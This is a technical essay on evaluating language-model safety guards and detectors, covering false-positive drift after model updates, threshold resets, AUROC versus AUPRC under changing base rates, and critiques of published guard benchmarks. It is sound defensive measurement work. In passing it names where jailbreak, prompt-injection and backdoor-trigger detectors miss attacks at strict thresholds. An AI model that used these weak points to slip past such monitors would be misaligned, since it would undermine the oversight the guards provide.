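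The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. That decrease followed an update to Mistral's instruction-following model. The TPR also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, so an operator who tracked only false positives would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Eight of the ten increases came from the nine comparisons that started from base models and used plain prompts. The other nine comparisons mostly involved models that already followed instructions, and they used each model's chat format where it had one. Shire and Kim therefore do not attribute the difference between the groups to the type of update.

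The change in FPR mostly follows from changes in the average and spread of scores on harmless inputs. Shire and Kim took the scores from before the update, shifted and stretched them to match the new average and standard deviation, and recalculated the FPR. In the second group, the calculated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cases, which included several layers per model. Among the 22 cases where the FPR changed appreciably, the calculated change was within that factor in 77%.

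The harmless-only test works well here because the operator can keep the prompts that set the threshold and score them again. In the first group, Shire and Kim compared the share flagged before and after each update, over 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The test detected 93.6% of the cases in which the FPR on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC detected 1.9%. In 88.6% of the remaining cases, the test correctly reported no such change.

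Retraining a classifier can also change what its scores mean. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method for security products that rescales the scores at each release so that a given score always corresponds to the same FPR, which lets customers keep their thresholds. In one test on held-out data, the actual FPR was within a relative 2.3% of its target for targets from 0.1% to 10%.

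### Separating threshold losses from ranking losses

Most new datasets differ in both harmful and harmless items, so a drop in accuracy can come from a badly placed threshold, a worse ranking, or both. Both occur in Fomin's results. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same sources, but 0.912 when Fomin left out each source in turn and pooled the predictions. For the six sources with official test sets, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

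The pooled AUROC hides much of this variation. Among sources with both malicious and harmless items, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Detection also varied between sources of similar attacks. The probes caught 90.8% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Testing only on harmless data could not have revealed this difference.

A better threshold would help with some sources but not others. Accuracy fell most, from 94.5% to 69.1%, on jayavibhav, a set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The best threshold for that set would raise F1 by less than one point, so most of the loss probably comes from the classifier ranking the prompts poorly. On deepset, another mixed set, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but the best threshold would raise F1 by about 8 points.

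The best thresholds for F1 were 0.73 on jayavibhav and 0.01 on deepset. Base rates cannot explain this difference, because if only the base rate changed, the F1 threshold would rise as harm became rarer. Half of jayavibhav is malicious, compared with 37% of deepset, so deepset should have had the higher threshold. The probes for the two sets were trained on slightly different data, but their scores must have shifted too.

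A large gain in F1 from a new threshold can also mislead. On BIPIA, a set of documents with embedded instructions, lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised F1 by 17 points. But 95% of BIPIA is malicious, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98. The probe's AUROC of 0.655 is better evidence of how well it separates the two classes.

### What resetting the threshold repairs

The usual remedy for these failures is to reset the threshold on local data. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for hidden triggers planted in language models. The detector's scores on clean text differed between conversation, mathematics, programming and summarization, but in all four, text with a trigger still scored differently from clean text on average. On summarization, the hardest of the four, AUROC was 0.874. *SpecGuard* concludes that operators should set the threshold on representative traffic rather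 than train a new detector for each dataset.

This advice works well when harmful and harmless scores move together. After the updates in the first group of Shire and Kim's study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The TPR stayed close to its earlier value or rose, except with the large Mistral update, where it fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset. The reset needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must come from the same population as the traffic.

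If scores have risen only for harmless inputs, raising the threshold to compensate reduces false positives but makes the guard miss more attacks, as it did for MTK. An operator who cannot tolerate an FPR of 24% may still be right to raise it, but the guard will catch far fewer attacks than it did in its original evaluation.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that does not separate the classes. In Xiao's two experiments combined, a reply that spread the malicious instruction outscored a legitimate reply only 52.7% of the time. The guardrail measures copying but has no information about whether the user asked for it. HiddenDetect had a similar problem on Llama-3, with an average AUROC of 0.591. At an FPR of 4.0%, it detected 8.5% of jailbreaks. These detectors need different inputs or new training.

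A reset also requires enough independent harmless examples. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest of *m* harmless scores. The true FPR is above 5% only if all *m* scores fell in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95^m. Gao uses this argument to show that an operator needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident of an FPR of 5% or less. The same calculation gives 299 for an FPR of 1%. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web application, had only 23 independent harmless tasks, so Gao set no threshold. Xiao's 192 replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template tend to get similar scores, the sample was effectively much smaller than 192.

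Even with enough examples, a threshold can fail on new tasks from the same source. Gao tested probes on an agent that reads emails, messages and other data containing planted instructions. The threshold, set on 100 harmless cases, was meant to keep the FPR below 10%, but two probe-based monitors flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of 75 new harmless cases. Gao calculated a 0.17% probability of getting a result at least as bad as the 18.7% by chance.

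An average FPR can also hide a group of users who get most of the false alarms. At the 5% budget, a monitor that read only the text flagged two of Gao's 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%. Both involved the messaging service Slack, where its FPR was 14.3%. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, but an operator who resets one threshold for all traffic would have to measure each group separately to see such a difference.

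Finally, some guards have no threshold to reset. Fomin prompted Llama-3.1-8B to label inputs as safe or unsafe, using four sets of instructions. Detection of malicious instructions embedded in documents ranged from 11% to 93%, and the FPR from 0.5% to 18.9%. The most sensitive version flagged 40.6% of one set of ordinary prompts and 91.1% of harmless emails. An operator could rewrite the instructions, but each new version would have its own detection rate and FPR and would need to be tested.

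## What AUPRC and AUROC show and what they leave out

Thresholds carry over badly between datasets, so an evaluator may prefer a metric that needs none, such as AUROC or AUPRC. A pure prevalence shift leaves AUROC unchanged but changes AUPRC, so comparing AUPRC across datasets has the same problem as comparing F1.

### Both areas on a list of ten prompts

A guard ranks ten prompts from highest score to lowest. The four harmful prompts are at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 7.

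| Rank of harmful prompt | Harmless prompts ranked below it | Precision if the guard flags down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 of 6 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 7 | 3 of 6 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

AUROC is the average of the middle column, 0.79. This is also the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful prompt ranks higher, 19 of 24. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is the average of the last column, 0.75.

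The base rate of this list is 40%. Adding copies of the harmless prompts, with the same scores, lowers the base rate and changes nothing else.

| Copies of each harmless prompt | Base rate | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Each harmful prompt still outranks the same share of harmless ones, so AUROC does not change. Precision falls because every harmless prompt ranked above a harmful one now counts 2, 10 or 100 times. Average precision cannot drop below 0.25 here, however many copies there are, because no harmless prompt outranks the top harmful one and precision at that rank stays at 1.

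*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows the same effect with two larger samples, one of 200 items at a base rate of 50% and one of 10,000 items at 1%. Each class has the same score distribution in both samples, so the ROC curves (TPR against FPR) coincide, but the average precision differs.

### What a random ranking scores

A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate. Its expected AUPRC is the base rate, because a random selection of items contains harmful ones in the same proportion as the whole dataset. AUPRC needs no threshold, but readers need the base rate to judge whether a value is good. An AUPRC of 0.65 is no better than chance on AegisSafetyTest, where 65% of prompts are harmful, but would be very good on traffic with a base rate of 1%. For the same reason, the AUPRC values OpenAI lists for its moderation model don't show which category the model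 handles best.

In small datasets the chance level is a little above the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* gives 0.512 for its balanced sample and 0.011 for the one at 1%. The excess arises because average precision uses only the ranks that hold a harmful item, and that item counts in its own favor. For *n* items, *R* of them harmful, the exact expectation is

(R − 1)/(n − 1) + [(n − R)/(n − 1)] × H/n

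where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. For the list of ten prompts this gives 0.53, well above the base rate of 0.40, so the guard's 0.75 is less impressive than it first appears.

### Hate speech detection on random tweets

Tonneau and colleagues report an average precision for hate speech detection of 9.4% on the 240,000 random tweets in *HATEDAY*, 40% on academic datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of short hand-built test cases.

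The three have very different base rates. Hate speech makes up 0.7% of the random tweets and about 69% of HateCheck's 3,728 English test cases. The rate varies among the academic datasets. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 of them in eight languages. Many contain tweets found by keyword search, and one collection of about 28,600 tweets is entirely hate speech. The table assumes an overall rate of 20% for the academic data.

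| Data | Base rate (chance level) | Average precision | Multiple of chance | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HATEDAY* | 0.7% | 9.4% | 13 | 9% |
| Academic datasets | 20% (assumed) | 40% | 2 | 25% |
| HateCheck | 69% | 87.2% | 1.3 | 59% |

The datasets rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. Detection on random tweets is the best of any dataset when measured as a multiple of chance, but the worst when measured as a share of the remaining distance. The base rate still affects both measures. Even a perfect classifier could not exceed 1.5 times chance on HateCheck, and the share of the distance shrinks as hate becomes rarer, even if the classifier ranks tweets just as well.

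A better question is what the average precision would be if the base rate fell to 0.7% and the scores in each class stayed the same. The formula for the odds that a flag is right can convert precision at any single threshold, but it can only set limits on the new average. The average is lowest if precision was the same at every level of recall. Assuming that precision never falls below the base rate, the average is highest if the classifier ranked some hateful items above everything else and gave all the remaining items the same score. The middle estimate in the table uses a smooth ROC curve, TPR = FPR^a, with *a* chosen to reproduce the reported average precision.

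| Starting data | Reported average precision | Lowest possible at 0.7% | Smooth curve at 0.7% | Highest possible at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, base rate 69% | 87.2% | 2% | 10% | 59% |
| Academic, if base rate 10% | 40% | 4% | 11% | 34% |
| Academic, if base rate 20% | 40% | 2% | 3% | 26% |
| Academic, if base rate 30% | 40% | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The reported 9.4% is within all four ranges. On the smooth curve, the change in base rate alone explains nearly all of the fall in average precision from HateCheck. It also explains nearly all of the fall from the academic datasets if 10% of their items are hateful. If 20% or 30% are hateful, the smooth curve predicts less than 9.4%, which would mean that the classifiers separated hateful tweets from others better on random data than on academic data. The calculation is rough because the base rate also varies between languages, but it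 shows that the fall in average precision is weak evidence that classifiers rank real tweets badly.

There is probably some score shift too. *HATEDAY* points to a mismatch between the groups that hate speech targets in academic datasets and those it targets on Twitter, and a classifier that has learned to detect hatred of one group may miss hatred of another. Comparing AUROC on the three kinds of data would show whether the ranking got worse, which the three average precisions do not show.

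The 9.4% is still the right figure for a platform that wants to delete tweets automatically, because the platform faces the real base rate whatever caused the low precision. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that fully automatic moderation is too error-prone. They find that having people review the flagged tweets would let platforms moderate more hate speech, but would require a lot of reviewing.

### Can the base rate change which classifier is better?

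In Arabic, Spanish and Indonesian, the best open model and Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, swap ranks on average precision between the academic datasets and *HATEDAY*. A badly chosen threshold cannot be the reason, because average precision does not depend on a single threshold.

A change in the base rate alone can reverse the AUPRC ranking of two classifiers if their ROC curves cross. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) cites a proof by Davis and Goadrich that one classifier's ROC curve is above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. Changing only the base rate does not move ROC curves, so a classifier whose ROC curve is above another's everywhere has the higher AUPRC at every base rate.

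For example, two more guards each rank ten prompts, four of them harmful. Guard C puts the harmful prompts at ranks 1, 3, 6 and 9. Guard D puts a harmless prompt first and the harmful ones at ranks 2 to 5.

| | AUROC | Average precision, base rate 40% | Average precision, base rate 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard C | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Guard D | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The second base rate again comes from making ten copies of each harmless prompt. Guard D has the higher AUROC at both rates, but its one mistake is ranking a harmless prompt at the top of the list, where a mistake lowers precision the most when harmful prompts are rare.

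The reversals between Perspective and the open models could come from the base rate, from score shift, or partly from chance, since 20,000 tweets at a 0.7% base rate contain only about 140 hateful ones. Reweighting the academic data to the same base rate would help separate these causes. If the order also reversed there, the base rate would be enough to explain the reversals.

### Which area should evaluators prefer?

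People often recommend using AUPRC instead of AUROC when one class is rare. Supporters can cite Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), who looked at classifiers in bioinformatics, where negatives often far outnumber positives, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They argue that ROC plots can look deceptively good on such data because readers misinterpret specificity, which is 1 − FPR. For example, Guard B from the earlier sections has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80%, which put it near the top left corner of an ROC plot, where a perfect classifier would be. But at a base rate of 0.7%, nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong, and a precision-recall plot would make this obvious.

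McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is no reason to prefer AUPRC for comparing models. They start by writing the two areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn, and average over those items:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all items flagged)

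For a given dataset, 1 − π is the same for every model. The two areas differ because AUPRC divides by the share of items flagged, which gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where the guard flags few items.

From this, McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any one mistake in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the mistake is near the top. A mistake here is a harmless item ranked directly above a harmful one. The first list of ten prompts has two, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 6 and 7. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 0.04, but swapping the upper pair raises average precision by 0.08 and swapping the lower pair by only 0.02.

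The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a model will be used, and also when missing a positive is very harmful, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

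A language-model-assisted search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only sources that do not make it. The most cited source recommends the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but does not claim that the area under it is the better metric.

That distinction settles much of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is about what readers will conclude from plots. A high AUROC can mislead a reader who wants to know how many flags will be wrong, but it can still rank two models correctly.

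#### Fairness between groups

McDermott and colleagues also object that a developer who selects models by AUPRC may improve results for a group with a high base rate at the expense of a group with a low one. If the difference in base rates is large and the model's scores are calibrated for the low-rate group, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the high-rate group.

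A simulation used two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each of 25 steps, the program made 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the one with the best AUROC or the best AUPRC. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Tests on four real datasets, which included criminal justice and hospital records, gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC tended to favor the high-rate group more as the difference in base rates grew.

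None of these tests used text classifiers, so the size of the effect for guard models is unknown. But hate speech is several times more common in some of the *HATEDAY* samples than in others, and a developer who pooled the languages and selected a classifier by AUPRC could favor the languages where it is most common. Computing AUPRC separately for each language avoids this problem.

#### Guards do not fit either recommendation well

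Missing a request for help with a weapon may do serious harm, and McDermott and colleagues consider that kind of harm a reason to use AUROC. They assume that people who most want to avoid misses will set low thresholds. But when 99% of traffic is harmless, an operator may be unable to tolerate an FPR above 1% even if each miss is serious, and AUROC mostly reflects performance at much higher FPRs.

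The five-score guard from the section on thresholds has an AUROC of 0.97. Of that area, 0.59 comes from FPRs between 41% and 100%, where no chatbot company would run the guard. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and catch few attacks at a strict threshold, as several did in the jailbreak tests. AUPRC gives more weight to the thresholds that operators use, but it varies with the base rate. For the same guard, average precision is 0.96 at a base rate of 50% and 0.36 at a base rate of 1%.

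### Proposed repairs

#### Partial AUROC

An evaluator can measure the area under the part of the ROC curve within the false-positive budget and divide it by the budget. The result is the average TPR over the FPRs that the operator would accept. For the five-score guard, this average is 0.66 for FPRs up to 3.6%, compared with a full AUROC of 0.97.

Partial AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Its chance level is half the FPR limit, so a random ranking scores 0.025 for FPRs up to 5%. But values from two studies are comparable only if both use the same limit, and a low limit requires many harmless items. AegisSafetyTest has 126, so for FPRs up to 1% the result depends on the scores of the one or two highest-ranked harmless prompts.

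#### Average precision at a reference base rate

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) adjusts precision so that a model's results can be compared across periods and groups with different base rates. It uses the earlier formula for precision, but replaces each dataset's own base rate with the same reference rate, π₀. This "calibration" of the metric is unrelated to probability calibration.

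Averaging this precision over the harmful items gives an average precision that cannot change when only the prevalence shifts. The result is the same as copying the harmless items until the base rate equals π₀ and then computing average precision. At a reference rate of 1%, each harmless prompt in the first list of ten counts 66 times, and average precision is 0.27.

The correction does not make a small test set more informative. If the top two prompts in that list swapped places, the corrected average precision would fall from 0.27 to 0.03. An estimate for rare harm depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores, and it is hard to estimate how many such items real traffic would contain from a dataset with few harmless items. The method also does not correct for score shift.

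#### Precision-recall-gain curves

Peter Flach and Meelis Kull proposed another repair in 2015. They rescale both precision and recall so that a value equal to the base rate becomes 0 and a value of 1 stays at 1. With the formula as given in *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for evaluating models,

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

and recall gain has the same form, with recall in place of precision. The area under the rescaled curve is called AUPRG. Straight lines between points are valid on this curve, which is not true of an ordinary precision-recall curve.

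Substituting the formula for precision shows what the rescaling does:

precision gain = 1 − FPR/TPR

The base rate has disappeared. Guard A has a precision gain of 0.89 and guard B one of 0.99 on any dataset where they keep their operating points. Recall gain is different:

recall gain = 1 − [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − TPR)/TPR

At a base rate of 0.7%, a TPR of 10% gives a recall gain of 0.94. TPRs between 0.7% and 10% therefore take up 94% of the horizontal axis, and all the thresholds at which the guard catches more than a tenth of harmful items fall in the last 6%. Siblini and colleagues consider the area hardly usable when positives are very rare, and this calculation supports their view. The area may work well on a test set where 30% or 50% of items are harmful.

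Flach and Kull published code for the curves, but *meval* notes that nobody has maintained it for years and that it has several known faults, so the toolbox includes a new version.

### Objections from people who test guards

GuardBench, a benchmark that combines 40 safety datasets, ranks guards by F1. Its maintainers rejected AUPRC because they found that it overemphasizes precision at the expense of recall, which hides important differences between models.

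McDermott and colleagues' proof partly supports them, because AUPRC gives the most weight to keeping false positives out of the top of the ranking. At a base rate of 6.3%, guard C had the higher average precision in the example above. But at an FPR of 17%, guard D catches all four kinds of harmful prompt, while guard C catches two. Guard D is the better choice for an operator who cares most about recall and can accept that many false positives.

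F1 is a doubtful replacement for AUPRC, though. Like AUPRC, it changes with the base rate, but it also depends on the threshold, so the two metrics can rank the same guards differently. Reporting TPR at a stated FPR would address the maintainers' concern directly.

#### When there is no score

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on policy violations in eight areas, such as finance, law and cybersecurity. They did not use AUPRC, partly because several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no score. Their other reason was that they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities from guards built on language models are calibrated.

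The first reason is sound because a guard that returns only a label has one operating point and no curve. Evaluation software will still compute an AUROC if someone enters the labels as scores of 0 and 1, but the result is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is balanced accuracy. Comparing it with the AUROC of a guard that returns real scores would be unfair to the label-only guard.

The second reason is mistaken, because neither area requires calibrated scores. Both depend only on the order of the items.

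Kang and colleagues instead reported F1, recall and FPR. On social media messages, Llama Guard 3 1B had an F1 of 46.7% and a recall of 44.1%, which together imply a precision of about 50%. The implied precision on cybersecurity is also about 50%. The benchmark pairs unsafe examples with safe ones, so its base rate should be close to 50% too. The guard's flags were therefore about as accurate as flags assigned at random, and AUROC probably would not have shown this much more clearly.

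#### When nearly all scores are the same

Some guards produce scores that are almost useless for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares ResponseGuard, which scores a chatbot's reply in one step, with a guard that first writes about 238 tokens of reasoning. Their F1 scores on replies are nearly equal (77.3% for ResponseGuard and 76.6% for the reasoning guard). But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores are at 0 or 1, and at an FPR of 1% it keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

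Tied scores can produce a loss of this size. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 85% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. No threshold gives it an FPR between 0 and 10%. An operator with an FPR limit of 1% could only flag a random tenth of the replies that score 1, which would reduce the TPR to 8.5%. The guard's AUROC would still be 0.875, because the usual calculation includes the area under a straight line across that gap.

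Running the guard several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score would probably add little, because only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed when the researchers made it write its reasoning again. Each verdict also took about 10 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for ResponseGuard. If the software rounded some scores, such as 0.9999 and 0.999999, to 1, the difference between the two log-probabilities might still put them in a useful order.

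A classifier that gives graded scores can be run at a strict threshold, but it may still perform poorly at the default one. When ResponseGuard checked replies sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of the harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones.

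## Published comparisons in which the threshold changed the ranking

Most published comparisons run each guard at its default threshold and rank the guards by F1. A guard can rank low because it separates harmful from harmless text poorly or because its default threshold is unsuitable. Readers can check which explanation applies when a paper also reports AUROC, AUPRC or the TPR at a fixed FPR.

### The Granite Guardian tables

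Padhi and colleagues published all of these metrics for nine guards in December 2024. IBM has since released newer versions of Granite Guardian, but the tables still show how much a ranking can depend on the metric. Four of the guards are compared below on the pooled data, where 41% of items are harmful. The default FPRs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard | F1, default | FPR, default | AUPRC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
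|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.758 | 14.3% | 0.846 | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.710 | 7.0% | 0.819 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.674 | 32.5% | 0.746 | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.659 | 6.0% | 0.803 | 61.7% | 22.4% | 6.8% |

Granite Guardian 2B beats Llama Guard 7B on F1 but has a lower AUPRC and catches fewer harmful items at all three fixed FPRs. It leads on F1 because it flags nearly a third of harmless items at its default threshold, which lowers F1 only slightly when 41% of items are harmful. Lowering Llama Guard's threshold until its FPR reached 10% would raise its F1 to 0.70.

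Both guards classified the same items, so neither the base rate nor the labels can explain this reversal. Padhi and colleagues trained Granite Guardian on prompts from a public collection that also supplied AegisSafetyTest and part of BeaverTails, but any benefit from the shared source would have gone to Granite Guardian.

Llama Guard 3 8B also catches more harmful items than Llama Guard 7B at an FPR of 1% but fewer at 0.1%. Its lead at 1% is probably too large to be chance. Llama Guard 7B's lead at 0.1% is much weaker evidence, because an FPR of 0.1% means only about seven false positives among the pool's 6,706 harmless items. With so few, the true FPR at that threshold could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.2%, and a handful of wrong labels could determine which model ranks higher.

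On ToxicChat, Google's ShieldGemma 27B has the lowest F1 of the nine guards (0.177) but the third-highest AUROC (0.880). Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.542 and an AUROC of 0.865. The two guards rank prompts about equally well despite the threefold difference in F1. With 362 harmful prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the gap between them is too small to conclude that ShieldGemma ranks prompts better. ShieldGemma's F1 is low because it flagged very few prompts. If its precision was 85%, as on the pooled data, it caught only about 10% of the harmful prompts.

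ShieldGemma's F1 of 0.177 is partly due to the policy it was given. The model scores text against a written policy, and Padhi and colleagues used only the "Dangerous Content" policy, which covers weapons, terrorism and self-harm. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audited ToxicChat's labels, reports that many of the dataset's difficult cases involve sexual content or harassment. A low score is often correct for such prompts under the narrow policy. A broader policy would probably have raised the F1 even at the same threshold, so 0.177 is poor evidence of how the model performs when used as intended.

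The top-ranked model on ToxicChat also depends on the metric. Granite Guardian 8B leads Llama Guard 7B on F1 (0.649 to 0.596), but Llama Guard 7B leads on AUROC (0.955 to 0.940). Both gaps are small enough that chance may have contributed.

On AegisSafetyTest, all seven Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models have a lower F1 than the 0.79 from flagging every prompt, although their AUROCs range from 0.78 to 0.86. Their default thresholds are far too high for a dataset in which 65% of prompts are harmful.

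### Tuned F1 against fixed F1

In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team reported F1 scores of 0.694 to 0.729 for its three models on ToxicChat, compared with 0.177 to 0.181 in Padhi and colleagues' tests. The team reported "optimal F1", which is F1 at the threshold that maximizes it. It also ran each prompt against six policies and kept the highest score.

The two papers used different versions of ToxicChat, but this can't explain the gap. *ShieldGemma* describes the full dataset, which has a lower base rate than the part Padhi and colleagues used, so a high F1 is harder to get. The improvement must come mainly from the threshold and the policies, but the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

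Some rivals in the same table did not get a tuned threshold. WildGuard returned only a label, so it had a single F1. The entry for OpenAI's moderation API on ToxicChat combines an F1 of 0.254 with an AUPRC of 0.588, and 0.254 cannot be the best F1 for scores with that AUPRC. If F1 never exceeded 0.254, precision at any recall R above 0.146 could be at most

0.254R / (2R − 0.254)

and the area under that limit, counting precision as 1 at lower recalls, is only 0.32. The F1 therefore comes from an untuned threshold or from different data. An untuned threshold is more likely, since the recall and precision that Lin and colleagues measured for the API on ToxicChat imply an F1 of 0.21.

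On ToxicChat, the API has an F1 of 0.254 and Llama Guard has 0.616, but their AUPRCs are closer, at 0.588 and 0.626. These figures come from two earlier papers, so the F1 scores and AUPRCs may not be based on the same data. Still, the API seems to rank prompts nearly as well as Llama Guard, and most of its F1 deficit comes from flagging too few of them.

The ShieldGemma team reports that ShieldGemma 9B beats WildGuard by 4.3 points of F1, averaged over two public datasets. It is 10 points ahead on OpenAI's moderation set and 1.4 points behind on ToxicChat. Both results use a threshold chosen with the test labels, so fixing the threshold beforehand might remove the lead. This makes the claim harder to accept than the team's other main claim, a 10.8-point advantage over Llama Guard in AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold.

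Tuned scores can also reappear in later papers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists F1 scores for ShieldGemma 9B and 27B on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set that match the optimal F1 scores in *ShieldGemma* to three digits. The 27B row also lists an F1 of 57.3% on HarmBench. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so the optimal F1 there is 100%, and the 57.3% must come from a fixed threshold. The row's average of 70.0% therefore combines optimal and fixed-threshold F1 scores.

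### Llama Guard's own test set

Inan and colleagues found the same pattern on their own test set of prompts, but it did not affect first place.

| Classifier | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| Azure | – | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 |
| OpenAI API | 0.764 | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 |

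At a threshold of 0.5, the OpenAI API is about as precise as Llama Guard but catches only a quarter of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard leads on both AUPRC and F1, so its first place does not depend on the threshold. However, the test uses its own developers' definitions of harm, which gives it an advantage. On OpenAI's moderation set, the OpenAI API has a slightly higher AUPRC than Llama Guard (0.856 versus 0.847).

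Azure's lead over the OpenAI API and Perspective in Inan and colleagues' comparison depends on the thresholds, so the ranking is not useful to an operator. Inan and colleagues chose Azure's threshold to suit the test data and left the other two at 0.5. About 48% of the prompts in their dataset are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.65, which is higher than Azure's. Lowering the thresholds for the OpenAI API and Perspective to zero would therefore put both ahead of Azure.

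### Ranking by recall

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ranked 14 guards by recall because they consider a missed harmful item worse than a false positive. Their benchmark has 79,331 items, 54.7% of them unsafe. They do not publish false positive rates, but their precision and recall figures imply the ones below.

| Guard | Rank by recall | Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
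|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 1 | 84% | 46% | 0.69 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 2 | 77% | 31% | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 5 | 69% | 25% | 0.72 |
| PoliteGuard | 9 | 59% | 54% | 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11 | 45% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12 | 33% | 11% | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 13 | 25% | 7% | 0.59 |

A ranking by recall alone favors guards that flag more, and a program that flagged everything would come first. PoliteGuard, a classifier built to detect impolite text, does barely better than flagging 59% of items at random, but it outranks ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on recall.

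Qwen3Guard catches 7 percentage points more of the unsafe items than Nemotron, but it also wrongly flags 15 points more of the safe ones. In this benchmark, that means about 1.8 extra false positives for each additional unsafe item it catches, which many operators would accept. With the same rates and a base rate of 1%, there would be about 218 extra false positives for each one.

The FPRs are not reliable estimates for ordinary chatbot traffic, because most of the "safe" items are borderline. All the safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that Perspective scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues labelled an item unsafe if its score was above 0.5, and about 79% of the items they counted as safe scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The paper's confusion matrices also don't match its tables for most of the guards. For example, the matrices imply a different FPR for gpt-oss-safeguard,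 21%, although both give 46% for Qwen3Guard. The FPRs above follow the tables, whose precision and accuracy figures are consistent with each other.

In their benchmark, Harsh and colleagues also unintentionally showed how the base rate affects F1. To test whether the ranking was stable, they raised the toxicity cutoff for the labels from 0.3 to 0.7, which lowered the share of unsafe items from 90.6% to 24.4% without changing the guards' verdicts.

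| Guard | F1, 90.6% unsafe | F1, 54.7% unsafe | F1, 24.4% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |

Changing the cutoff completely reverses the order of the five guards by F1. Harsh and colleagues' conclusion that their ranking is robust to the cutoff holds for recall but not for F1. They also justify the 0.5 cutoff by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their figures F1 peaks at 0.4 for all five guards.

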